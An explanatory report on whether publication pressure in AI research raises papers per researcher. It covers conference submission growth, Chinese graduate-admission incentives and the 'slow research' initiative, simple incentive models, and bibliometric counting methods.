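# Publish or perish in AI research: is output per researcher rising, and can it be sustained?

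## What "publish or perish" means and how AI research is published

"Publish or perish" describes the pressure on academics to publish steadily to find a job, keep it and win promotion. A good publication record also draws attention to researchers and their institutions, which can help them keep their funding, according to the book chapter *Publish or perish*. In artificial intelligence (AI), a common claim is that this pressure has led each researcher to publish more papers than before, at a pace the field cannot sustain.

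The claim is that publication pressure raises output per researcher. Publication pressure is the degree to which a researcher's job, degree, funding or standing depends on publishing. Output per researcher is the number of papers divided by the number of researchers in a given period, and it depends on how one credits papers with several authors and who counts as a researcher. Either can change without the other. If universities start to expect five papers from a job candidate instead of three, pressure rises, even if candidates cannot write any faster and output stays the same. A tool that makes papers quicker to write can raise output in a department whose hiring rules have not changed.

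### Where the phrase comes from

Eugene Garfield, who developed the citation index for science, was the first to search for the phrase's origin, after the biologist Joshua Lederberg asked him for the original reference. In *What Is The Primordial Reference For The Phrase 'Publish Or Perish'?*, Garfield (1996) reports that the oldest source he could find was a 1942 book by Logan Wilson. Later searches of digitised books found older sources, which Vladimir Moskovkin reviews in *Origin and evolution of the "publish or perish" phenomenon*, an article on the research metrics blog Leiden Madtrics.

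The earliest known use of the phrase in print is in a 1928 article by the sociologist Clarence Marsh Case. Case thought that the quality of American sociologists' publications fell as their quantity rose, and blamed universities for applying "publish or perish" when they decided on promotions. The other reasons Case gave were that publishing had become easier and that the big publishers were pressing for textbooks.

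The phrase may be older in speech. Isaiah Bowman in 1934 and Robert Speight in 1935 both credited it to the American geographer William Morris Davis, who meant it as advice to publish new knowledge so that it would not perish. Both believed that Davis had used it in 1904, as Moskovkin notes in *The “Publish or Perish” Phenomenon*, but that date depends on what people remembered some thirty years later. Moskovkin suggests an even earlier origin, in the nineteenth century, because the phrase appears in a 1973 German-language book about the Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt, who died in 1897. This evidence is weak, since an author writing in 1973 could easily have used a phrase that was common by then.

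The phrase took on its threatening sense largely at Harvard, where James Bryant Conant was president from 1933 to 1953. Leiden Madtrics reports that "publish or perish" became university policy under Conant, and Harvard could dismiss academics who published too little. In the best-known case, two economics lecturers, J. Raymond Walsh and Alan Sweezy, lost their posts in 1937. Observers disagreed about how much publishing had to do with it. A student committee concluded that the two had most likely published too little because they gave most of their energy to teaching, while others suspected that Harvard objected to their left-wing views. Irwin Ross, who described the affair in 1940, also wrote that during the Great Depression many young people saw academic life as a refuge and universities had far more candidates than posts.

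### Conferences in place of journals

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, which accept submissions all year round. Three of the largest AI conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each takes place once a year, and a paper in its proceedings counts as a finished publication, while many other fields treat a conference talk as a step towards a journal article.

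AI researchers also publish in journals. NeurIPS (2026) lists *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* among those that accept papers on a rolling schedule. It invited only 88 journal papers to its 2026 meeting, compared with the 5,290 papers its main track accepted in 2025.

A conference sets one deadline for everybody, so thousands of papers arrive in the same few days and reviewers have to read them in the same few weeks. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, each paper has its own timetable, as *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out.

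The deadlines also fall close together. NeurIPS set its paper deadline for 6 May 2026 and its decision date for 24 September. ICLR's 2027 call for papers set deadlines of 18 September for abstracts and 25 September for full papers. An author whose paper NeurIPS rejected therefore learned of the rejection one day before full papers were due at the next big conference, although the abstract was due six days before the decision. Sending a rejected paper to another conference, or to a later round of the same one, is called resubmission. As a result, one piece of work can be counted in several conferences' submission totals.

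Review works much the same way at all three conferences. Authors submit a paper without their names on it. Three or four reviewers each write comments and give it a score. The authors reply in writing, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The program chairs, who run the selection for the whole conference, make the final decision.

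The leading conferences accept about a quarter of their submissions. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of main-track submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. ICML accepted 26.6% in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of that conference. ICLR (2026) reported in a retrospective that it accepted 27.4% in 2026, down from 32% the year before.

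These rates are percentages of all valid submissions, including papers that authors later withdrew. At ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many presumably after seeing poor reviews. The conference accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that stayed in until the decision.

A conference that accepts a roughly constant share of submissions, rather than a fixed number, publishes more papers when submissions rise. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025 and 5,357 in 2026, according to its fact sheet, even though its acceptance rate fell. Physical space sets an upper limit, but the NeurIPS chairs wrote that they finished comfortably below their venue's capacity in 2025.

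Reviewers are unpaid and are largely the same people who submit papers. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Conferences increasingly require people who submit papers to review papers too, a rule known as reciprocal reviewing. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the rule for ICLR 2027. Anyone named on three or more submissions must review at least six papers. Each submission must also supply one qualified author to review at least three, unless none of its authors qualifies. ICLR's program chairs warned in September 2026 that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough reviewers for all the work people want to publish.

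Most AI researchers share their work without waiting for peer review, by posting it as a preprint, usually on arXiv, a free online archive. Other researchers can read, use and cite a preprint months before a conference decides whether to accept it, and some preprints are never submitted to a conference. "A paper" in AI can therefore mean at least three things: a preprint, a submission or an accepted publication. A rise in one need not mean an equal rise in the others. Conference acceptance still matters to careers. ICLR's chairs describe it as a signal that helps institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the importance of a result often becomes clear only years later.

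### How fast submissions have grown

ICLR began in 2013 with 67 submissions, according to *iclr statistics* on Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference data. It received 19,525 for 2026. NeurIPS, which holds its fortieth meeting in 2026, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives a total of 30,709 for 2026, citing the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a Japanese research institute. That would be a 42% rise in one year.

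*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives submission counts for both conferences in 2024 and 2025, but notes that sources count submissions at different stages. The organisers of ICLR 2026, for example, report 19,525 valid, correctly formatted submissions, while Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* lists 19,814. Differences of this size are small compared with the growth in submissions.

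| Conference | Edition | Submissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2013 | 67 | Paper Copilot |
| ICLR | 2017 | 490 | Paper Copilot |
| ICLR | 2018 | 1,013 | Paper Copilot |
| ICLR | 2024 | 7,262 | *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* |
| ICLR | 2025 | 11,603 | ICLR |
| ICLR | 2026 | 19,525 | ICLR |
| NeurIPS | 2020 | 9,467 | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS | 2024 | 15,671 | *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* |
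| NeurIPS | 2025 | 21,575 | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS | 2026 | 30,709 | Arbuzov and colleagues |

The numbers for ICLR 2027 are unofficial and less certain. In October 2026, AI researcher Denny Zhou wrote on social media that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous editions combined, and attached a table of yearly counts. Hiemstra (2026), who shared a screenshot of the table on Mastodon, put the number of ICLR 2027 submissions at 60,000. The table's last entry, 55,972, is probably the total for all earlier editions rather than the ICLR 2027 count, because it is listed next to 2026 and roughly equals the sum of the counts for 2013 to 2026.

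Arbuzov and the same co-authors also expected ICLR 2027 to pass 60,000 submissions, based on a report in *Nature*. ICLR makes its reviews public, which allows a firmer but narrower count. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that 40,458 submissions had public ratings by early November 2026, not counting papers that authors had already withdrawn. The comparable number for ICLR 2026 was 18,791, so by this count submissions more than doubled in a year.

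### What the totals leave open

Growth on this scale is often offered as proof that AI researchers publish too much. It cannot settle the matter, because the claim depends on the answers to three other questions:

- Do individual AI researchers publish more than they used to?
- If they do, is publication pressure the cause?
- What exactly would be unsustainable?

Take individual output. Suppose that a conference receives *S* submissions from *A* different people, that the average submission has *k* authors, and that the average person's name is on *m* submissions. Multiplying *S* by *k* gives the number of author names on all the submissions together, and so does multiplying *A* by *m*. It follows that

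*S* = *A* × *m* / *k*.

The total number of submissions can double because twice as many people submit, even if each person's output stays the same. The average person's name can also appear on more papers while the total stays the same, if the number of authors per paper grows at the same rate. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors. If the average submission had five authors, the average person was on 1.6 submissions; if it had seven, the average person was on 2.3. Combined totals from several conferences are an even worse guide to output per person, because some papers are resubmitted and counted more than once.

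There has been a similar debate about science as a whole. Plume and van Weijen (2014) attributed the growth in published articles across all fields to new authors, whose numbers rise every year as the world's population of researchers grows. Determining whether AI follows that pattern requires data on authors, which conference totals do not include.

The cause is less certain. ICLR's chairs wrote that as jobs in universities and industry become more competitive, both newcomers and established researchers feel pressure to use AI tools to produce far more papers. The chairs see the submissions, so their opinion deserves some weight, but it is still an opinion, and it combines two causes that Case listed separately in 1928, promotion rules and easier publishing. The chairs also note that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantial part in research. According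 to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), ICLR's totals do not establish that automation caused the increase, and Arbuzov and colleagues say they cannot tell what caused the jump in 2027. Comparing researchers who face different amounts of pressure, or following the same researchers before and after their employers change what they reward, would give better evidence that pressure is the cause.

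"Unsustainable" can mean at least four things here. Authors might be unable to keep up the effort. The field might run out of people able to review the papers. Readers might be unable to find the work that matters. ICLR's chairs already worry about this, and they call separating signal from noise the most important function of review. Or the results might become less reliable because authors and reviewers spend less time checking them.

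Reviewers can be overloaded even when authors are not. The amount of reviewing depends on the total number of submissions, so newcomers and resubmissions can overwhelm reviewers even if no individual's output has risen. Authors' effort depends on how many papers each person works on and how long each one takes. If software does more of the writing, researchers could double their output without working longer hours, but reviewers would still have twice as much to read.

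## What rewards AI researchers for publishing more, and whether the pressure has grown

People in AI can benefit from publishing before they have a research job. In China, many undergraduates try to publish at leading conferences to win a place in graduate school. Papers also count towards degrees, jobs, promotions and grants, though different people make each decision. Many of the most detailed accounts of these rewards come from China, where a public argument in late 2026 led students and professors to describe how they use papers.

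### Admission to graduate school

Strong students at many Chinese universities can enter graduate school on their university's recommendation, without sitting an entrance exam. Universities rank candidates by grades, and often also by competition prizes, research projects and papers. Candidates must then find a professor who will take them. *创新谈丨让想做“慢科研”的人能慢下来* (张, 2026), a comment piece in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, calls papers "hard currency" for getting into graduate school this way, for doctoral applications and even for internships.

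侯 (2026), in the *China Science Daily* article *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, describes several students, including one under the pseudonym Cheng Zhenfei. He spent his first year working for grades and stayed in the top five of his programme. In his second year he found out where earlier students had gone, and concluded that grades alone would not get anyone from his university into a leading one. He spent three months learning the basics of AI, then told a supervisor that he wanted a first-author paper for his application. By the time he applied, he had one conference paper accepted and two under review. He emailed possible supervisors more than 300 times in one month, and from May to July he worked online for six research groups at five universities at once. He won a place at the University of Science and Technology of China.

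Papers seem to help most at the first screening. One group at a leading university shortlisted more than 200 students before sorting them by interviews, project tasks and internships. In Cheng's interviews, professors mainly asked how complete his papers were and how much of the work he had done. Another student, under the pseudonym Qin Li, won a place at Zhejiang University without a paper. The only research on his CV was a project for a student innovation contest and his own attempt to use a new network architecture. So some professors accept students who have not published, but applicants rarely know in advance which professors will.

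### Degrees, jobs and grants

Doctoral students may also need papers to graduate. A growing number of Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, have dropped this requirement, according to Times Higher Education. Tsinghua published its new policy on academic evaluation in April 2019 and spent five years extending it to its departments, as 杨 (2025) describes in *China Youth Daily*. Students at other universities may not notice much difference, because most departments and research groups still required a paper even where the university did not, the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2024) reported. A national law that took effect in January 2025 lets each institution set its own detailed standards for a degree.

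Supervisors want students to publish because they use journal papers to apply for grants, to show that a funded project is complete, and to pass promotion and performance reviews. Supervisors who have provided time, equipment and money often feel that the effort was wasted if no joint paper results. Some university rankings also count papers, and some heads of department present the year's total in their annual reports. 文汇报 also gives a scholarly reason for requiring publication: unpublished manuscripts often have too little data or a thin explanation, and authors usually improve them by answering reviewers.

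Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, describe a similar process in software engineering, a neighbouring field that also publishes at selective conferences. University rankings lead universities to base promotion on papers at selective venues. Academics then submit more papers to those venues, the venues become more selective, and authors resubmit their rejected papers. This leaves everyone less time to read a candidate's work, so employers count papers instead. They report that people in the field say a new PhD needs about ten good papers to get a good academic interview, and as many for a job in industry, but they provide no hiring records to support this.

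Tenure standards can rise without anyone deciding to raise them. *Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025), a study of business schools, notes that tenure committees typically compare a candidate with people who recently came up for tenure. If AI departments do the same, one unusually productive group of assistant professors will raise the standard for the next group.

Whether companies still count papers is less clear. Xue Tianfan, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 侯 that universities and corporate recruiters have realised that paper counts no longer identify good candidates, because people with AI tools can publish without understanding their subject well. But Shaw and her co-authors describe employers who still use the counts. Neither account is based on data from recruiters.

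Travel money is a smaller reward. Universities and other funders commonly pay for researchers to attend a conference only if they are presenting a paper there, according to Shaw and colleagues. A student who wants to meet possible employers there may therefore first need an accepted paper, and even then may not get a visa. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that few Chinese researchers came to the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Bremen. An Bo, one of the organisers, said this was largely because visa officers in Guangzhou refused many applications.

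### China's ranked list of conferences

When Chinese students talk about an "A-class paper", they are using a grade from the China Computer Federation's (CCF) list of recommended conferences and journals. The federation is a professional society, but Chinese universities use its grades in promotion and performance reviews. The current seventh edition dates from March 2026, according to NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition* (2026), a copy on a personal website.

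In 2026 the federation moved IJCAI from grade A to grade B, but Chinese researchers still sent it more than 4,000 papers that year, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网 concludes that the list may influence authors less than people assume, and that researchers in areas such as planning and knowledge representation still see IJCAI as hard to replace.

The evidence for this is weak. 雷峰网 gives no earlier figure for Chinese submissions, so 4,000 could be a rise or a fall. Authors submit months before a conference meets, and some may have sent their papers before the downgrade. A grade B paper also still has some value, since Cheng sent one of his to a grade B conference. IJCAI also introduced a fee for authors with several submissions in the same year, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the grade.

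### The "slow research" initiative

In September 2026 Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, interviewed an undergraduate who had just started his third year. The student had already submitted a first-author paper to ICLR, but could not clearly explain what problem it addressed, why the problem mattered or what was new. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had run the experiments and finished in two months. When Han asked why he was in such a hurry, he said his classmates had already submitted many papers, and he had heard that doctoral programmes in Hong Kong required three A-class papers.

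On 16 October Han and more than 100 colleagues, mostly in computer science and AI, published a joint statement on "slow research". In it, they urged undergraduates not to do research just to collect papers. They also promised not to screen doctoral applicants by number of papers, and to look instead at understanding, thinking and potential. The public list had 120 names, according to *从本科开始卷AI顶会论文？* (2026), an article by the science outlet *The Intellectual* on the NetEase (网易) portal.

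Han later said that "deep research" would have been a better name. He wanted students to carry out a whole project, from reading the literature and forming a hypothesis to designing experiments and analysing the results, however long it took. Xiu Yuliang, a signatory at Westlake University, said it was secondary whether the project led to a publication.

Many people welcomed the statement at first. Then students noticed that the signatories included professors who had turned them down, and professors who published a great deal. A popular insult compared the signatories to people who get on a bus and weld the doors shut behind them. The technology outlet Jazzyear found that the 119 signatories it could identify had a mean of 27 papers each in 2025 and a median of 21.

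Those numbers include every paper with the professor's name on it, so they reflect the size of the research group as well as the professor's own work. Publishing that much does not break the promise, which was about admissions. But the students had a point, because a group that publishes more than 20 papers a year needs members who publish. One signatory told 网易 that professors do not fully control the pace, because their own students are in a hurry to publish.

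The students also objected that they had too little time. Huang Yating, who studies education at Zhejiang University, told 侯 that a project often takes six months to a year from the first reading to a decision on the paper. Students need something to show before the admissions summer camps in their third year, so one who follows the professors' advice to start slowly may have no work to show when applying.

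Critics answered with a "fast research" statement, arguing that students would have to work fast as long as the rules rewarded speed. They asked the professors to make slower research part of the rules. The professors replied that they could not change their universities' graduation requirements or the reviews of their own contracts, and that admission to their own groups was one of the few things they controlled. One of them said that a responsible supervisor can tell whether a student is ready for a doctorate, but that nobody can guarantee every supervisor is responsible. Research ability is also hard to measure in a standard way, so the paper count is difficult to replace.

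Even an undergraduate who believed the promise would have good reason to hurry to publish, because a student who writes to 300 professors needs a CV that will satisfy the ones who count papers. Many students did not believe it. Qin had written to professors on the list and received few replies, which put him off the initiative, although a professor may ignore an email for many reasons. The promise would do more to change students' behaviour if most professors made it and students could see whom those professors admitted.

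### When another submission pays

The students' reasoning can be written as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a conference accepts a paper, *V* the value of an accepted paper to its author, and *c* the author's own cost of preparing and submitting it. Submitting pays when

*pV* > *c*.

This condition leaves out reviewers' time because the author does not compensate reviewers for it. If that time is worth *r*, an author who had to compensate them would submit only when *pV* > *c* + *r*.

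As a hypothetical example, suppose that an author values an accepted paper as much as 100 days of work, and that a new paper takes 20 days. Writing and submitting it is worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is above 20%. Leading AI conferences accept about a quarter of submissions, so an average paper is just worth the work. If software cuts the work to five days, a paper with a 6% chance is worthwhile too. If preparing a rejected paper for another conference takes only two days, a 3% chance is enough.

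Suppose that four reviewers each spend half a day on the paper, or two days in all. If the author had to count that time too, the minimum chance would rise from 20% to 22% for the new paper, but double from 2% to 4% for the resubmission. Leaving out reviewers' time therefore distorts the decision most when submitting takes the author little time.

The condition is even easier for undergraduates to meet, because a paper can help them before a conference has decided whether to accept it. In 侯's article, a student asking Cheng for advice lists a class rank of second out of 25 and one paper "under review". If a submission alone is worth *s* on an application, submitting is worthwhile when *s* + *pV* > *c*. If *s* is larger than *c*, this holds even for a paper with no chance of acceptance.

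*V* also depends on how evaluators treat a long list of papers. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, uses two formulas for the value of *N* papers to a professor, with γ setting the scale in both. Every paper adds the same amount under γ*N*, while each paper adds less than the one before under γ log(1 + *N*). With natural logarithms, the first paper adds 0.69γ, the fifth 0.18γ and the tenth about 0.10γ.

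The professors quoted by 侯 describe something close to the second formula. Xue says the difference between two papers and four matters little, and Han thinks one paper as the main author is plenty for a single conference deadline. Students who publish as much as they can are behaving as if the first formula applied. If the professors are describing their own decisions accurately, some of the students' effort comes from a misunderstanding, and clearer information would reduce it. Han has said the signatories most wanted to close this gap.

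### Why publishing becomes a contest

Better information would not remove the whole problem, because the value of a paper also depends on how many papers other people have. Suppose 200 applicants, each with two papers, compete for 10 places, and each applicant's chance is proportional to their share of all the papers. Everyone then has a 5% chance.

| What happens | Chance for the applicant who acts alone | Chance for each of the others |
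|---|---|---|
| Everyone has two papers | 5% | 5% |
| One applicant doubles to four | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone doubles to four | 5% | 5% |
| All but one double to four | 2.5% | 5% |

*Chances are rounded. The numbers are an illustration.*

An applicant gains by doubling their output, whatever the others do. When they all double, each is back at 5%, but they have done twice the work and reviewers have twice as many papers to read. The last row shows the position of a student who slows down when the others don't.

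Wang formally models this idea in admissions to American doctoral programmes in economics. Many applicants first work as research assistants to a professor, usually for low pay, hoping for a strong recommendation. In the model, each assistant has either high or low ability, which neither the professor nor the admissions committees can see. The professor first decides how much to invest in AI and how many assistants to hire. Each assistant then chooses how hard to work, and the professor sends the committees a good or a bad recommendation. The committees have a fixed number of places and want the most able students.

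The main assumption is that the chance of admission with a good recommendation falls as more applicants have one. If committees fill all 100 of their places from 200 well-recommended applicants, each applicant has a one in two chance. If AI makes all the assistants more productive and 400 of them earn good recommendations, the chance drops to one in four. Each professor still has a reason to use AI, because otherwise their assistant will fall behind. Wang concludes that assistants can end up worse off even though they have become more productive.

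Wang also describes what he calls "effort laundering", in which an assistant uses AI to produce polished work without much thought, so evaluators can learn less from the work about the person who submitted it. Han's interview with the undergraduate who could not explain his own ICLR paper fits this description, and a signatory told 网易 about a very similar student who had used AI tools to complete a paper. Wang expects evaluators to pay more attention to how applicants work and think, as Han did by asking questions.

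The model shows what follows if places are fixed and good recommendations lose value as they become common. It contains no data on AI admissions, and places are not always fixed. *从卷绩点到卷活动，保研围城里的大学生* (吴 and 赵, 2026), which covers students of all subjects, reports that several leading Chinese universities now recommend more than 30% of their students for exam-free admission to graduate school, yet competition has become fiercer. One explanation is that students are competing for the best places, whose number has not grown as quickly.

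As a real example of the contest, the same article reports that several universities replaced fine-grained marks with broader grades to take pressure off students. An economics student at Fudan University found that many people who used to get a B+ now got an A−, so transcripts improved while rankings fell. Students then looked for an advantage elsewhere, in competitions, social projects and papers.

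Jiang models a contest for space in journals rather than for admissions, simulating 30,000 business academics and 100 journals in three tiers over six years, the usual time before a tenure decision. Academics write papers at a steady average rate and try the top tier first. They move down a tier after reviewers reject a paper or three editors in a row turn it down without review. Top-tier editors reject 70% of papers without review, compared with 30% in the lowest tier. Jiang then adds AI, first for some of the academics and then on a scale that makes submissions grow exponentially. Early users benefit at first, but the journals cannot publish more papers, so acceptance rates fall sharply, and academics still working towards tenure suffer most.

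Humanities scholars in China already face limits like these. 裴 and 何 (2025) reported in *China Youth Daily* on a journalism lecturer whose contract required three papers in leading journals within three years. She submitted eight papers in March 2025, and by June the journals had rejected them all.

AI conferences accept more papers when they receive more, so AI researchers can all have longer publication lists, unlike Jiang's business academics. But the university places and jobs they apply for have not increased at the same rate, so each paper helps its author less than before. 侯 calls this paper "inflation".

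Two things could weaken the contest argument. Relative standing stays the same only if everyone increases output by the same proportion, and students in well-equipped groups can probably increase theirs more easily. Extra papers also have some value if they teach the author something or add to knowledge. Han doubts that rushed papers teach undergraduates much. He took on one student with several papers and another with none. The one with none did better, but two students are too few to settle the question.

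### Whether the pressure has grown

To tell whether pressure has grown, and not only whether it is intense, it would help to know how many papers new doctoral students and new professors had when they were chosen each year. Repeated surveys that asked researchers the same questions would also help. The accounts from Chinese students and professors describe 2026 in detail but include no such data from year to year. Shaw and colleagues give ten papers as the standard for new PhDs but no earlier number to compare it with.

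Some formal rules have become looser, including those at Tsinghua and Peking, but informal evidence suggests that the pressure to publish has grown. Han says that more and more undergraduates treat publishing as a goal, and students told 侯 that they now aim to join a laboratory in their second year. 网易 mentions a Chinese laboratory that had ten papers at a leading computer vision conference in 2026, seven with undergraduate first authors. Some undergraduates therefore publish at a high level, but one laboratory's results in one year cannot show a trend.

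The rumour about three A-class papers is older than the current argument. 侯 reports that Xue heard the same number when he was applying for a doctorate at a top North American university, and made it his target. He later realised that his supervisor had never treated it as a requirement. An unnamed signatory told 网易 about having two papers and sleeping badly for half a year over the missing third. In these accounts, the supposed requirement has not gone up. More students may believe in it now, or believe in it earlier, but neither article gives a count.

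Competition for graduate places may have grown because there are more students. Chinese universities planned to admit 435,000 students to computing degrees in 2024, over 40,000 more than the year before. The number rose again in 2025 and fell by 1.1% in 2026. Students who began a four-year degree in 2024 will not apply to graduate school until 2027, so these larger intakes have not yet affected competition. Their effect will also depend on the number of graduate places, which 侯 does not give.

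Economics has better long-term data, at least on competition for journal space. Wang cites Card and DellaVigna's finding that submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while acceptance rates fell from about 15% to 6%. The same measure would be of little use in AI, where the leading conferences still accept about a quarter of a much larger number of papers.

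Shaw and colleagues draw on a survey of 280 people in software engineering. More than 18% had been an author on over 20 papers in the previous three years, and over 40% named reviewing or publishing as their greatest source of stress. The second figure combines the stress of writing papers with that of reviewing them. The survey was also conducted to prepare for a conference session on the future of the field, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

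*Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the current system of large AI conferences is unsustainable. It examines 405 threads about conferences, posted on Reddit's machine learning forum from 2022 to 2025, and scores them with VADER, a program that judges the mood of a text mainly from a list of positive and negative words. VADER rated over 71% of the threads as negative. Of those, 34.6% contained terms linked to mental health, such as "anxiety", "burnout" or "stress". That is about 100 threads, or a quarter of the total, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that it was 35% of all the threads.

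Someone with an unfair review has more reason to post on Reddit than someone with a routine acceptance. Word lists also misclassify technical writing. A calm question about what to do with a rejected paper contains the negative word "rejected", and "stress" may refer to a stress test. The method section mentions only two categories, "Negative" and "Mixed/Neutral", with none for positive threads.

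The biggest gap in this evidence on growth is that Chen and colleagues combine all four years and have no earlier period for comparison. Even if their score of 71% is accurate, the score in 2015 could have been higher or lower. They also do not compare conference threads with others on the same forum, so some of the negativity may just be how people write there. Many complaints about conferences concern poor reviews, travel costs or visas, which can upset people who feel no particular pressure to publish.

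Chen and colleagues also write that doctoral students in AI are under immense pressure, but the two studies they cite on researchers' wellbeing cover academia in general and sustainability research rather than AI.

Their other measure of pressure, listed under "research pressure metrics", is the number of papers per professor. But output can rise for reasons other than pressure, and if rising output counts as proof of rising pressure, it is impossible to test whether pressure caused the rise.

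## How papers per researcher are counted

Papers per professor is only one measure of output per researcher, and other measures can fall in the years when it rises.

### Crediting a paper with several authors

Waltman and van Eck (2015) define three common rules for counting papers in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*. Whole counting, which they call full counting, gives every author credit for one full paper. Fractional counting gives each of a paper's *n* authors credit for 1/*n* of a paper. First-author counting gives credit only to the first-listed author, because that person often contributed most.

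Suppose four researchers publish four papers in a year. Ana and Ben each write one alone. Carla and Dev write one together, with Carla's name first. All four write the last paper together, again with Carla's name first.

| Researcher | Whole | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Carla | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

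The four researchers are equally productive by whole counting. Fractional counting puts Ana and Ben ahead, and first-author counting puts Carla ahead. The whole counts add up to eight, although there are only four papers. Critics often object to this, according to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), but whole counting can still be a useful measure of how many projects a person is involved in.

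First-author counting does not work where authors list their names alphabetically. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025), which compares fields within computer science, assumes that authors at theory conferences do this and ignores the order of names there.

There are many other methods besides these three. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32, of which 20 divide the credit for a paper according to each author's place in the list. Gauffriau also cites a check of 99 studies of publication data, which found that the choice of counting method could have changed the results of two-thirds of them.

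*Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) uses an unusual rule that credits each ICLR submission only to whichever of its authors has the most submissions. A paper by a professor with six submissions and a student with one counts only for the professor. By this rule, papers per author rose from 1.81 in 2021 to 1.93 in 2023, but these figures are not comparable with averages from the other methods.

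### How lists can grow while papers per head fall

Under fractional counting, the shares of each paper add up to one, so everybody's shares together add up to the number of papers. Let *P* be the number of papers, *A* the number of active authors (people with at least one paper that year) and *Q* their mean fractional output. Then

*P* = *A* × *Q*.

The second identity is the earlier relation between a conference's submissions and its authors, rearranged to give papers per person. Let *W* be the mean whole count, or the average length of a person's list for the year, and let *n̄* be the average number of authors per paper. The number of author names on all the papers equals both *A* × *W* and *P* × *n̄*. It follows that *P*/*A* = *W*/*n̄*. Since *P*/*A* is *Q*,

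*Q* = *W* / *n̄*.

In the example, each person is on two papers and the average paper has two authors, so mean fractional output is one.

Suppose that the following year the same four people write three papers, all together. Each person's list grows from two papers to three, but the group's output falls from four papers to three, or from 1 to 0.75 per person. The lists grow despite the lower output because the average number of authors per paper doubles from two to four.

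Something similar happened across all fields of science. Plume and van Weijen used Scopus, a large database of academic publications, to compare 2003 with 2013. In 2013 the average author was on 2.31 papers and the average paper had 4.15 authors, so dividing total papers by total authors gives 0.56 papers per author. Over the decade, the number of papers the average author was on grew by about 0.9% a year, while papers per author fell by about 0.8% a year.

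The second identity holds for the average of a whole population, but not for each person in it. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, calculated fractional output by dividing each person's number of papers by their average number of co-authors. For a person with one solo paper and one paper with nine authors, the usual method gives 1 + 1/9, or 1.11, while dividing two papers by an average of five authors gives 0.4.

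In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, a study of computer science papers, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove both identities and use the first to split growth in papers into growth in authors and growth in output per author. For example, if the number of authors grows fourfold and output per author doubles, the number of papers grows eightfold. Taking logarithms gives log 8 = log 4 + log 2, so two-thirds of the growth comes from more authors and one-third from higher output per author. If output per author falls but the number of papers still grows, the increase in authors accounts for more than 100% of the growth.

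The same split works for first-author counting if the average covers only people who were first author at least once. In the first year of the example, that excludes Dev and leaves three people, with a mean of 4/3 first-author papers each.

Dividing the growth in papers between more authors and more output per author does not identify its cause. Fanelli and Larivière point out that technicians, statisticians and heads of laboratories may now be listed as authors on papers where they once would not have been. Adding a technician's name can raise the number of authors and lower output per author, even though nobody's work has changed. Publication pressure could also encourage this, so it may have contributed to the growth in papers even if most of that growth comes from more authors.

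### Professors, active authors and people who stay

Suppose a professor has three students, each of whom writes one paper a year with the professor and nobody else. The professor then takes on three more students who do the same.

| | Three students | Six students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3 | 6 |
| Papers per professor | 3 | 6 |
| Papers per person | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Professor's fractional output | 1.5 | 3 |
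| Each student's fractional output | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a professor's group grows from three students to six and each student still writes one paper a year, papers per professor double. Papers per person rise only slightly, because the group has grown from four people to seven. Fractional counting does not remove the doubling when only professors are counted, because the professor's fractional output doubles too. The professor does more work, with twice as many projects to supervise, but no paper is written any faster.

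Chen and colleagues divide the number of papers by "effective faculty", a count in which a professor who works in *n* areas adds 1/*n* to each. They adapted this count from Luo, who splits each professor evenly across areas, regardless of how many papers they have in each. Someone with 19 papers in machine learning and one in databases therefore counts as half a professor in each area.

For machine learning, Luo counts 22,851 papers from 2019 to 2023 and about 1,717 effective faculty, or 2.7 papers per professor a year. The paper count includes every paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, whoever wrote it, but the faculty count includes only professors, so a company laboratory that doubles its output raises papers per professor even if no professor works with it.

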